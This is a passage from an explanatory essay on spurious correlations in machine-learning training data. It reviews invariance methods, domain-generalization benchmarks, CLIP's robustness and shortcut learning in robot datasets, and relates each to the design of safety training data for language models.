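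Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is more troubling, because a neural network can behave differently in different regions of its input. They construct a model that uses only the intended features on inputs close to those from the training environments, but also uses the spurious cues on all other inputs. The model matches the intended rule on nearly all the training data, so IRMv1's penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a model produced by pooled training on nearly every input, and its accuracy can fall almost to zero if the cues reverse. Ruling out such a model requires training environments that cover the range met in use, and they expect pooled training to do just as well with that much coverage.

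They prove that such a model exists and that the objective hardly penalizes it, but not how often training would produce one. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the model can in effect memorize which region belongs to which environment. However, they also show that if the inputs take finitely many values and the environments differ along a sufficiently smooth (analytic) path, almost any two environments are enough for full IRM to identify every invariance. If the path is merely continuous, even infinitely many environments from one stretch of it may not be enough, because the relation can change direction further along.

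### How different the environments are

The counts are little help in working out how much data each environment must supply, so Zhou and colleagues define a separation parameter, γ. For each spurious feature, they compute its average value in each environment given the intended features, then take the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They take the largest squared gap across the spurious features, average it over the data, and take the square root. In the worked example, which is the smallest case of their main model, γ is the difference between the two values of m. It is 0.5 for the environments at 1 and 0.5, and 2 for those at 1 and −1.

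Below a critical number of examples per environment, no method can reliably recover the intended features. This number is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of feature dimensions, k the number of intended ones and E the number of environments. Multiplying by E gives the total number of examples, which then depends on γ but not on how many environments share the data. Halving γ quadruples the total. By this scaling, the pair at 1 and 0.5 needs about 16 times as much data as the pair at 1 and −1.

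A large γ can still hide an unexposed cue, because it records only the largest gap. A developer might collect refusal data in twenty languages, with very different shares of harmful requests in each, while every harmful request still comes from a chat without tools. To detect this, Zhou and colleagues list the strengths of all the cues in environment e as a vector μₑ and build the environment-difference matrix

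F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments

The intended features are identifiable, apart from rare coincidences, if F has full rank, d − k, meaning that every combination of cues changes strength between at least two environments. Since E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments, the same number that Rosenfeld and colleagues reached.

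Full rank is sufficient but not always necessary. In their default synthetic experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 20 features, four of them intended, and only four environments, although full rank would require 17. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of intended features their method found rose from 20%, roughly chance, to 100%. These features were easier to separate than most because each was either intended or spurious. Checking features one at a time could not find a cue spread across many of them, as it might be inside a neural network.

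Even with enough data, finding the intended rule may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues start from a problem in which a few of many features jointly predict the answer, and they assume that no fast algorithm can find those few. They then add one cue whose strength differs between two environments. An exhaustive search would find the intended features from a manageable number of examples, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve the problem assumed to be hard. The proof depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case. The added cue is easy to spot, and the hard part is finding the intended features among the rest. This could still matter for safety training, because a model that discards one cue won't necessarily learn the intended rule next.

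Zhou and colleagues also tested three image datasets: Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair and the cue is whether the person is male. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the cue is the background. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land. The GroupDRO method minimizes the error of the worst group instead of the average error.

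| Dataset | Diversity | Plain pooled training | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low | 54% | 61% | – |
| Colored MNIST | High | 76% | 84% | – |
| CelebA | Low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | High | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | High | 84% | 86% | 87% |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, the diversity of the data mattered more than the training objective. Plain pooled training on the high-diversity data beat every method trained on the low-diversity data, and the choice of method made little difference once diversity was high. This fits larger benchmark comparisons, in which pooled training has been hard to beat.

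"Diversity" means something different on the two photographic datasets, however. For Colored MNIST, it is the difference in the color's reliability between training environments, either 0 or 0.8. For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues used the strength of the bias that the environments share as a proxy, with 0.9 as low diversity and 0 as high. Removing a shared bias is like moving the average of m to zero, which helps pooled training whether or not the environments differ, so the CelebA and Waterbirds rows are better evidence for breaking a correlation than for varying it. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat pooled training by seven points even at γ = 0, where the environments did not differ, so some of its advantage must have another source.

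Zhou and colleagues suggest first training a pooled model, then measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. If the typical variation is small, they recommend collecting more diverse environments before collecting more examples. This check can only measure differences among environments the developer already has, so it would not reveal that none of them includes an agent with tools.

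### Which assumptions fail for language models

The exact counts and sample sizes do not carry over to language models, because their main assumptions fail:

- **Linearity.** A language model is a highly nonlinear function of its text. It can follow the intended rule in familiar kinds of conversation and another rule elsewhere, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction.
- **Gaussian features.** Words are discrete, and many conditions that matter, such as whether the assistant has tools, are simply present or absent. Nobody knows how many spurious dimensions text has, so a developer cannot work out d − k + 1.
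- **A stable rule.** The theory assumes that some set of features has the same relation to the right answer everywhere. But the right response to "clear out the old customer records" depends on whether the assistant has tools. A rule that also takes account of the tools could be stable, but a method that looks only for what chats and agents have in common might discard the distinction. Data sources with different labeling guidelines cause the same trouble, since even a perfect description of the request would not predict the label in the same way in each.

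Invariance methods also need someone to divide the data into environments. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, call this a paradox because choosing environments that reveal the spurious correlations requires already knowing which correlations are spurious. Their method learns a distribution over data transformations during training, such as changes in how strongly color correlates with the label, and they report better worst-case accuracy on standard image benchmarks. Someone still has to supply the set of possible transformations. Changing colors and rotating images are obvious candidates for photographs, but it is much harder to write a transformation that turns a chat into a realistic agent task and adjusts the right answer where necessary.

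Safety data differs from the worked example in a way that favors pooled training. In the example, the cue was useful because Y contained noise that X could not explain. If careful reviewers label every request correctly, the label follows from the request and its context, and a cue adds nothing once the model has recognized the harm. Arjovsky and colleagues argue in a dialogue at the end of their paper that pooled training can find a rule that has no errors in any environment, though it may need data from a great many environments. A model may still learn the keyword because it is easier to learn or because the training data lacks cases that contradict it. Comparing environments helps with the second problem only if at least one of them contains such cases.

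## What domain-generalization benchmarks have found

Researchers have compared invariance methods with plain pooled training in several large experiments, mostly on images. The standard test of domain generalization is to train a model on several environments and then measure its accuracy on a new one. In the popular PACS dataset, the environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, so a model might be trained on the first three and tested on sketches. Researchers hold out each environment in turn and average the results.

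### Pooled training against its rivals

By 2020, researchers had published results for more than thirty algorithms designed for this problem, but the results were hard to compare because each team used its own datasets, network sizes and ways of choosing settings. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran nine algorithms, including pooled training, under identical conditions on DomainBed, their suite of seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and held-out environment, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

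Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing settings such as λ, the weight on IRM's penalty. The first was to check each model on held-out data from the training environments. The second was to leave one training environment out of training and check the model on it, which assumes that environments come from a common population, as Fisher assumed of farms. The third was to check the model on data from the test environment. A real developer could not do this, but it shows how much accuracy might improve with better settings. The table gives average accuracy across the seven datasets for six of the algorithms.

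| Algorithm | Settings chosen on familiar data | Settings chosen by leaving one environment out | Settings chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooled training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No algorithm beat pooled training by more than a point, however the researchers chose the settings. CORAL, which pushes a network's features to have the same averages and covariances in every environment, led by 0.2 points when the researchers chose the settings using familiar data.

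IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, the dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made to demonstrate IRM. With settings chosen on test data, IRM scored 70.2% on it and pooled training scored 58.5%. With settings chosen on familiar data, IRM scored 51.8% and pooled training scored 52.0%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged almost two points less than pooled training, even with settings chosen on test data.

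Pooled training did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz put more work into it than earlier teams had. They used a larger network, tuned it carefully and applied data augmentation, which here means random crops, flips and color changes to the training pictures. Their version scored 85.7% on PACS, while the best earlier result they found from any method was 84.5%. They suggest thinking of augmentation as removing features, since a model that sees every object in random colors gains little from color. Augmentation helps with a spurious cue only if the developer's alterations happen to disrupt that cue.

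Pooled training, though hard to beat, reached only 47.2% accuracy on photographs of wild animals from unfamiliar camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned whether anyone should expect a network trained on realistic photographs to recognize cartoons. They remarked that a developer who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

### Hospitals, cameras and code repositories

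Some DomainBed environments are artificial, such as digits rotated by fixed angles. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose environments arise in practice, including photographs, medical images, molecules, online comments and computer code. The table gives results for six of them. For comments and reviews, the third column gives the average over everyone. The fourth gives the score for the worst-served group in the comments row and for reviewers at the tenth percentile in the reviews row. In the other rows, the fourth column covers environments or periods absent from training. The scores are accuracies, except those for the camera traps, which are F1 scores that count rare and common species equally.

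| Task | Environment | Familiar conditions or average | New conditions or worst-served group | Best of CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals | Camera trap | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Detect tumors | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Classify land use | Region and year | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Rate product reviews | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Complete code | Repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
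| Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

The specialized methods helped substantially only with the toxic comments. On the camera traps, IRM scored 15.1, less than half of pooled training's score.

A lower score in a new environment can mean that the environment is harder. Wheat heads, for example, are more difficult to count where farmers plant them densely. To account for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model where possible, using a training set of about the same size that included data from the test environment. This raised accuracy on the test fields from 49.6% to 63.3% for wheat, and from 32.3% to 48.6% for land use, much larger gains than any of the specialized methods achieved. The model and the task were the same in both runs, so most of the shortfall came from what the original training data lacked.

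WILDS overrepresents changes in conditions that hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets in which performance dropped substantially. Many of the changes they examined in Amazon and Yelp reviews, across years or product categories, caused only modest drops. They also left out records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Predictions were much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not help. Broader coverage cannot fix unreliable labels, and Koh and colleagues think the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

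Two other results are relevant to how developers should test models. In the land-use task, performance differed between world regions only when the model was also tested on later years, so testing each change separately would have missed the problem. A separate validation set from unfamiliar environments was generally at least as useful for choosing models as one from familiar environments, which is the reverse of the DomainBed result. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because their datasets have many more environments, which differ less from one another than cartoons do from photographs.

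Zhou and colleagues (2026) still describe invariance methods as helping only in some cases, and they argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. Meanwhile, many researchers have turned to models pretrained on huge collections of web data, which raises the question of whether such data makes special methods unnecessary.

### Giving rare groups more weight

GroupDRO improved accuracy on the worst-served group of comments by 14 points because the training data already contained that group, only in small numbers. The method, which Sagawa and others developed for neural networks, replaces the average error with

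minimize over θ: max over groups g of R_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and R_g is the average error in group g. A group usually combines a right answer with a value of the suspected cue. In the correlated refusal data from earlier, the groups are the four combinations of harmfulness and the keyword. The table compares a model that follows the keyword with an imperfect one that goes by harm and errs 6% of the time in every group.

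| | Share of data | Errors of keyword model | Errors of harm model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, keyword | 47.5% | 0% | 6% |
| Harmful, no keyword | 2.5% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmless, keyword | 2.5% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmless, no keyword | 47.5% | 0% | 6% |
| Average over all cases | | 5% | 6% |
| Average over the four groups | | 50% | 6% |
| Worst group | | 100% | 6% |

Judged by average error, the keyword model is slightly better. Judged by the worst group, it is useless. As Matymov and colleagues explain, implementations often minimize a smooth substitute for the maximum:

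(1/λ) · ln( (1/k) Σ exp(λR_g) )

Here k is the number of groups. For small λ the expression is close to the plain average of the groups' errors, and as λ grows it approaches the worst group's error. At λ = 5 the keyword model scores 0.86 and the harm model 0.06.

A simpler method is to balance the groups and then train as usual. The developer can keep 25 cases from each group, which leaves only 100 of the 1,000, or keep all the data and give each of the 50 exceptions 19 times the weight. Those 50 cases then carry half of the total weight, and a large network may memorize them. GroupDRO has a similar weakness. Once a network fits every training example, the training error is near zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Developers therefore combine GroupDRO with regularization, which limits how closely the network can fit individual examples.

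On the toxic comments, CORAL and IRM reached 65.6% and 66.3%, about ten points above pooled training. Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to their implementation, which balanced the data by showing the model minority-group examples more often, rather than to the invariance penalties. GroupDRO scored about four points higher than CORAL and IRM, but all three remained far below the 92.2% average.

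A third option is to retrain only the last layer of the network, which turns its internal features into an answer. The developer first trains on all the data, then freezes the earlier layers and refits the last one on a small balanced set. Matymov and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Kirichenko and others. This approach can work if ordinary training has produced features for both harm and the keyword but given the keyword too much influence. If the earlier layers never learned to represent harm, refitting the last layer cannot add that feature.

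All these methods require the developer to know the cue. GroupDRO and balancing need its value for every training example, while last-layer retraining needs it only for the small balanced set. A developer who groups requests by keyword gets no protection against a cue in the chat format. Other methods try to avoid this requirement by training once, then training again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. But this also gives more weight to mislabeled examples. If 20 of the 950 typical refusal cases were mislabeled, a keyword model would appear to fail on about 70 cases, and more than a quarter of the examples given extra weight would be mislabeled.

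More fundamentally, these methods cannot reweight a group that has no examples. If the safety data includes no harmful requests to an agent, labeling the rest carefully does not fill that gap.

A developer who knows the cue exactly may be able to remove it from the input. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to outline each object in a photograph and classified the objects separately. One version replaced everything outside the outline with gray and enlarged what remained. Accuracy rose on all five datasets with misleading backgrounds or accompanying objects, reaching 100% on one and nearly that on Waterbirds. Picking the right object is the hard part, and one of their ways of doing so relied on knowing the correct answer. Text has no comparable outline, since whether a request is harmful often depends on the surrounding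 words.

### Diversity and coverage in CLIP's training data

The hope that large datasets would make such methods unnecessary comes largely from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs. It can classify a picture without further training by checking which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a swan", fits best. Earlier image classifiers had mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled pictures, nearly all photographs. Their accuracy typically fell 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected to resemble the original, while CLIP's fell six. CLIP also did much better than the earlier classifiers on sketches, artworks and objects photographed from odd angles.

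Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out why. Since more accurate models tend to do better on every test, they measured effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on a shifted test beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the curve that ImageNet-trained models follow. If such models score 75% on ImageNet and 63% on the shifted test, a new model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of six points.

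CLIP's robustness had five candidate explanations: the amount of data, its distribution, the use of captions in training, the wording of the phrases at test time, and the objective of matching images with text. Earlier experiments had ruled out the amount of data, since training on random subsets of the same data changed accuracy but not effective robustness. To test captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained some models on the captions and others on the ordinary labels for the same images. Both kinds had roughly the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP's.

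Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from training. They trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr images without their text, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text contained exactly one category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Varying the test phrases in more than a hundred ways and applying several matching objectives to ImageNet pictures made little difference to effective robustness. They concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

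The experiments are good evidence against the other explanations, but crediting diversity for the result is an interpretation, because Fang and colleagues changed which collection the images came from without measuring or varying diversity itself. A web collection could help because its variety leads a model to learn what swans look like in general, or because it contains sketches of swans. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes that the models in these experiments had low accuracy, so the result might not hold for more accurate ones.

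To separate the explanations, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that closely resembled those in the test sets and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell by a relative 11% on sketches and 6% on artworks and similar depictions, so near-copies explained only a small part of CLIP's success. This seemed to favor diversity as the explanation, although the remaining data still contained millions of other drawings and paintings.

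Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed images by style as well as removing near-copies. They labeled 19,000 random images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and trained classifiers to tell photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. Even after the earlier removal of near-copies, at least 6.4% of the images, or around 11 million, were renditions. The team extracted 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from a 200-million-image version of LAION. They cleaned the test sets in the same way and trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of equal size.

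| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The photographs-only model had as many training images as the others and did slightly better on photographs, but it was less than half as accurate on renditions. The ratio of its accuracy to theirs stayed at around 0.4 for most rendition tests as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap. Fifty-seven million photographs must cover a great range of objects, places and lighting, and that variety might have taught the model to ignore style.

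There was some transfer between photographs and renditions. A score of 17.8% is far above guessing, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Adding renditions to a fixed set of photographs also slightly improved accuracy on photographs. But a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did. The best overall mixtures had at most three times as many of one kind as of the other, although the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which kind should be in the majority.

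The study covers only one pair of styles and one fairly small CLIP architecture, with accuracies of around 40%. To keep other images out of the photographs-only set, the team also discarded every doubtful image. This removed more than half of the genuine photographs, so the set may be narrower than the web in ways other than style. That could affect the comparison with the random sample, but would affect the comparison with the mixtures much less, because the mixtures differ from the photographs-only set only in the images the team swapped. For this kind of change, the evidence favors coverage over learned invariance as the main source of CLIP's advantage.

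### Backgrounds that web data does not balance

A dataset can include every condition and still contain a spurious cue if some combinations of conditions are much more common than others. The web has photographs of polar bears on grass, but many more on snow. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal to find out whether CLIP relies on such pairings. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they compared an "easy" background, on which a CLIP model did well, with a "hard" one, on which it did badly. That model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

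Across all 45 animals, the CLIP model's accuracy dropped by 30 points between easy and hard backgrounds. This figure overstates the general problem, because Wang and colleagues used the same model to choose the backgrounds and kept only animals for which the background changed its accuracy by more than five points. Results from other CLIP models give a better estimate of the general problem.

| Model size | Training images | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
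|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Smaller (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Smaller (ViT-B/16) | Filtered for quality, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | Filtered for quality, 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

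Five times as many images reduced the drop by less than two points. This would be expected if the additional images paired animals with backgrounds in much the same proportions, since a larger sample doesn't make a model trained on pooled data rely less on a cue unless the correlation also weakens. Larger models and better-filtered data helped more. The table cannot show whether filtering weakened the pairings or just made the models better at recognizing animals.

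Wang and colleagues also found that the hard backgrounds affected models trained on ImageNet less than CLIP models. But they had looked for backgrounds that CLIP handles poorly, while many earlier tests were based on the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Which model looks more robust depends partly on which model's weaknesses the test was designed around. *From What to How* (2025), whose tests included 50 known artifacts of ImageNet, found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, though worse at handling ambiguous words and text inside images.

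The drop may also have causes other than the background. For example, flamingos photographed against the sky are often flying, while those in water are standing. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid groups of related image patches from CLIP to see which ones its answers depended on. The model they examined misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Reliance on the background accounted for 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% of those on the hard ones. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. By these figures, background-driven errors make up about a tenth of the gap between the two sets.

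That estimate is probably too low, because Agarwal and colleagues looked for the parts of the picture that supported the wrong answer. Suppose a model can barely tell two kinds of bear apart and normally uses snow to decide. When the bear is on grass, the model will look at the bear itself and choose the wrong kind. Their method would count this error as confusion between two similar animals, even though the missing snow caused it.

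Experiments that keep the animal and change only its surroundings avoid this problem. Waterbirds, for example, pastes birds onto new backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of the same birds on land. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories in 20 settings each, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs, with almost no drop for some categories and more than 50 points for others. Part of this drop may come from the editing, which can make pictures look unnatural in ways that also reduce accuracy. Even so, CLIP clearly uses backgrounds, despite having been trained on hundreds of millions of images.

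### Conditions that a large dataset leaves out

If CLIP's robustness comes mostly from coverage, its good results on sketches are not evidence that it will handle kinds of pictures missing from the web. Similarly, a language model may behave well in a new test because it has learned the intended rule, or because its training data contained situations like the test. To find out which, developers would have to search that data for similar situations, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for renditions, and not just for copies of the test questions.

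Choosing training data by average score can lead a developer to neglect rare conditions. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions in CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on photographs by about 0.75 points and raised its accuracy on renditions by 23 points. If the small drop is not due to chance, the photographs-only model scores higher overall on any test in which fewer than about 3% of the pictures are renditions. A developer who chose the mixture by overall accuracy on such a test would leave the renditions out.

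The partial transfer from photographs to renditions suggests that training data need not cover every condition equally. A model trained on a wide range of related cases may need relatively few examples of a new condition, as CLIP needed fewer renditions after seeing more photographs. But someone still has to notice that the condition is missing and supply those examples.

Later training can also reduce the benefits of a broad dataset. In OpenAI's original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), a version adapted with 16 labeled ImageNet pictures per category matched the unadapted model on ImageNet but was less robust on the shifted tests. Andreassen and others, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness declined almost steadily during fine-tuning. A language model pretrained on many kinds of situations could lose some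 of that breadth in the same way if its safety training uses only one kind.

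## How badly arranged diversity strengthens spurious cues

Pooling safety datasets to cover more kinds of situation can create a spurious cue, even if the team behind each dataset controlled conditions well enough that nothing irrelevant predicts the right answer within it. If each team used its own format and gathered its own kinds of request, the format reveals which dataset an example came from, and so which requests to expect.

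Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines more than a million recorded robot episodes from datasets that different teams gathered independently. Xing and colleagues, who trained the robot that followed the camera viewpoint instead of its instruction, examined 27 of these datasets and found that only 165 of their 182,158 tasks overlapped between datasets. The images hardly overlapped either. When researchers plot images by similarity, those from common computer-vision datasets intermingle, while the OXE datasets form separate clusters. In a simulated scene, the team told three robot models trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a coke, a task found only in another dataset.

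### How much the viewpoint reveals about the task

Let u be a factor that matters for the task, such as the instruction, and v one that does not, such as the camera viewpoint. Xing and colleagues measure the link between them with normalized mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. For example, specifying one of eight equally common viewpoints takes three bits. I is the number of bits that knowing either factor provides about the other. The ratio is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

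Now pool two datasets of equal size that have no instructions and no viewpoints in common. Within each dataset, instruction and viewpoint are independent. The viewpoint therefore reveals which dataset an example belongs to, which is one bit, and nothing further about the instruction, so I = 1. Specifying an instruction takes one bit for the dataset plus the average entropy inside the two datasets:

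H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2

The same holds for v. If C is the sum of the four entropies inside the datasets, substituting gives

Ī = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

| Contents of each dataset | C | Ī | Instructions still possible once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 instruction, 1 viewpoint | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 instructions, 2 viewpoints | 4 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 8 instructions, 8 viewpoints | 12 | 0.25 | 8 of 16 |
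| 1 instruction, 64 viewpoints | 12 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 |

Xing and colleagues take the formula as support for collecting more diverse data within each dataset. This is right for the third row, where a model that uses only the viewpoint still has eight instructions to choose from and must read the instruction to do well in training. But the viewpoint gives exactly one bit of information about the instruction in every row, and the ratio falls only because the denominator grows. Variety in the irrelevant factor also increases the denominator, so the ratio is just as low in the last row, even though the viewpoint there completely determines the instruction.

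For datasets that overlap, they derive an upper bound:

Ī ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

K is the sum of four fractions. Two are the shares of each dataset's examples whose instruction also occurs in the other dataset, and two are the same shares for viewpoints. K ranges from 0 with no overlap, where the bound equals the earlier formula, to 4 with complete overlap, where the bound is zero. At C = 4, raising K from 0 to 2 lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.33.

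The reasoning is that a viewpoint found in both datasets doesn't reveal which one an example came from. This is true only if the viewpoint is equally common in both, which the proof requires but Xing and colleagues do not state. Suppose two datasets share two instructions and two viewpoints. The first instruction and the first viewpoint each appear 90% of the time in one dataset and 10% of the time in the other. Both datasets contain every instruction and viewpoint, so the bound is zero, but the actual value of Ī is 0.32. Including a few examples of every condition in every dataset is therefore not enough.

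How different the datasets look also matters. Xing and colleagues analyze a linear model whose weights start at zero. At the first step, the update to a factor's weight is proportional to the factor's covariance with the right answer. Moving the two datasets' viewpoints t times as far apart multiplies that covariance by about t, so the model at first learns a cue that differs starkly between datasets faster than an instruction that differs by a few words. The OXE datasets have this imbalance, since their instructions resemble each other more than their pictures do. Safety data may have it too, because a chat and an agent's transcript can differ by thousands of words of tool descriptions, while a harmful request and a harmless one may differ by a single word.

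### Ten viewpoints and a third object

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues had a simulated robot arm move a bowl from one of ten starting positions to a plate. One dataset paired some of the positions with one range of camera angles, and a second paired other positions with another range. The tests swapped the pairings. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three trained models rely less on the viewpoint. More starting positions per dataset also reduced this reliance, except in the model that receives no language instruction. The team chose the ranges by searching for the point at which behavior changed, so the results show the direction of the effect but not its usual size. Wider ranges may have helped partly by bringing the training angles closer to the test angles.

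They then increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on the swapped pairings fell to zero for MiniVLA, the small model they tested. When five tasks shared each of the two viewpoints, knowing the viewpoint only narrowed the ten tasks to five, but now it identifies the task. The second dataset has more diverse viewpoints, yet Ī rises from about 0.46 to 1.

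The real-robot experiment started with demonstrations of two instructions, each filmed from a different camera. The team fine-tuned π₀, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, and then tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The second used an image-generating model to redraw each training image as the other camera would have seen it. People watched recordings and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the viewpoint, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if they could not tell.

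| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The experiment was small, with 20 demonstrations in each original dataset and ten trials per condition. If the success rates average over both swapped pairings, the two remedies differ by about four trials out of twenty. The team also didn't compare adding the third object with adding the same number of demonstrations of the original pairings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having more data. The drop in the shortcut score from 0.6 to 0 is harder to attribute to chance or to more data alone, because extra demonstrations of the original pairings would only have repeated the cue.

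Xing and colleagues call the third object a "bridge" between the datasets. It worked even though the first object still appeared only from the first camera, which left much of the correlation in place. If the new demonstrations made up half of the footage from each camera, Ī fell only from 1 to 0.4. More importantly, the viewpoint no longer determined the task. A robot that always reached for the first object when it saw the first camera's view would now fail on every third-object demonstration filmed from that camera. The robot could still have fit every demonstration by following the instruction for the third object and going by viewpoint otherwise. It apparently did not learn this rule, perhaps because always following the instruction is simpler.

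Single datasets can fragment in the same way. In one part of OXE, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and this happened to coincide with changes of task, so the background predicted the task. In another part, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, which did no harm. Safety data that a company collects in batches could have a similar accidental correlation if each batch covers a new kind of request and uses that month's system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

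They advise fixing the factors that matter little or are hard to vary, and varying the rest systematically and independently. They note that the developers of two leading robot models, π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided OXE and built controlled datasets of this kind. This fits the theory, though those models differ from their predecessors in many other ways.

### Asking Nature several questions at once

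Agricultural researchers argued over the same choice a century ago. In a 1926 article, Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted research station in England, advised experimenters to ask only one question at a time. Russell's statistician, Fisher (1926), called this rule "wholly mistaken" in *The arrangement of field experiments* and argued that Nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, suggests that Russell's article probably prompted Fisher's.

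*Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) illustrates the case for the questionnaire with an imaginary quarrel between two researchers studying a crop new to their country. One studies fertilizers and the other studies varieties. The fertilizer researcher has to grow some variety, and picks the one that seems best. Three years later the other researcher announces a better variety, and nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. The variety results have a similar problem, because they all come from plots with one standard level of fertilizer. Both experiments were well controlled, but neither tested the combination that farmers will use.

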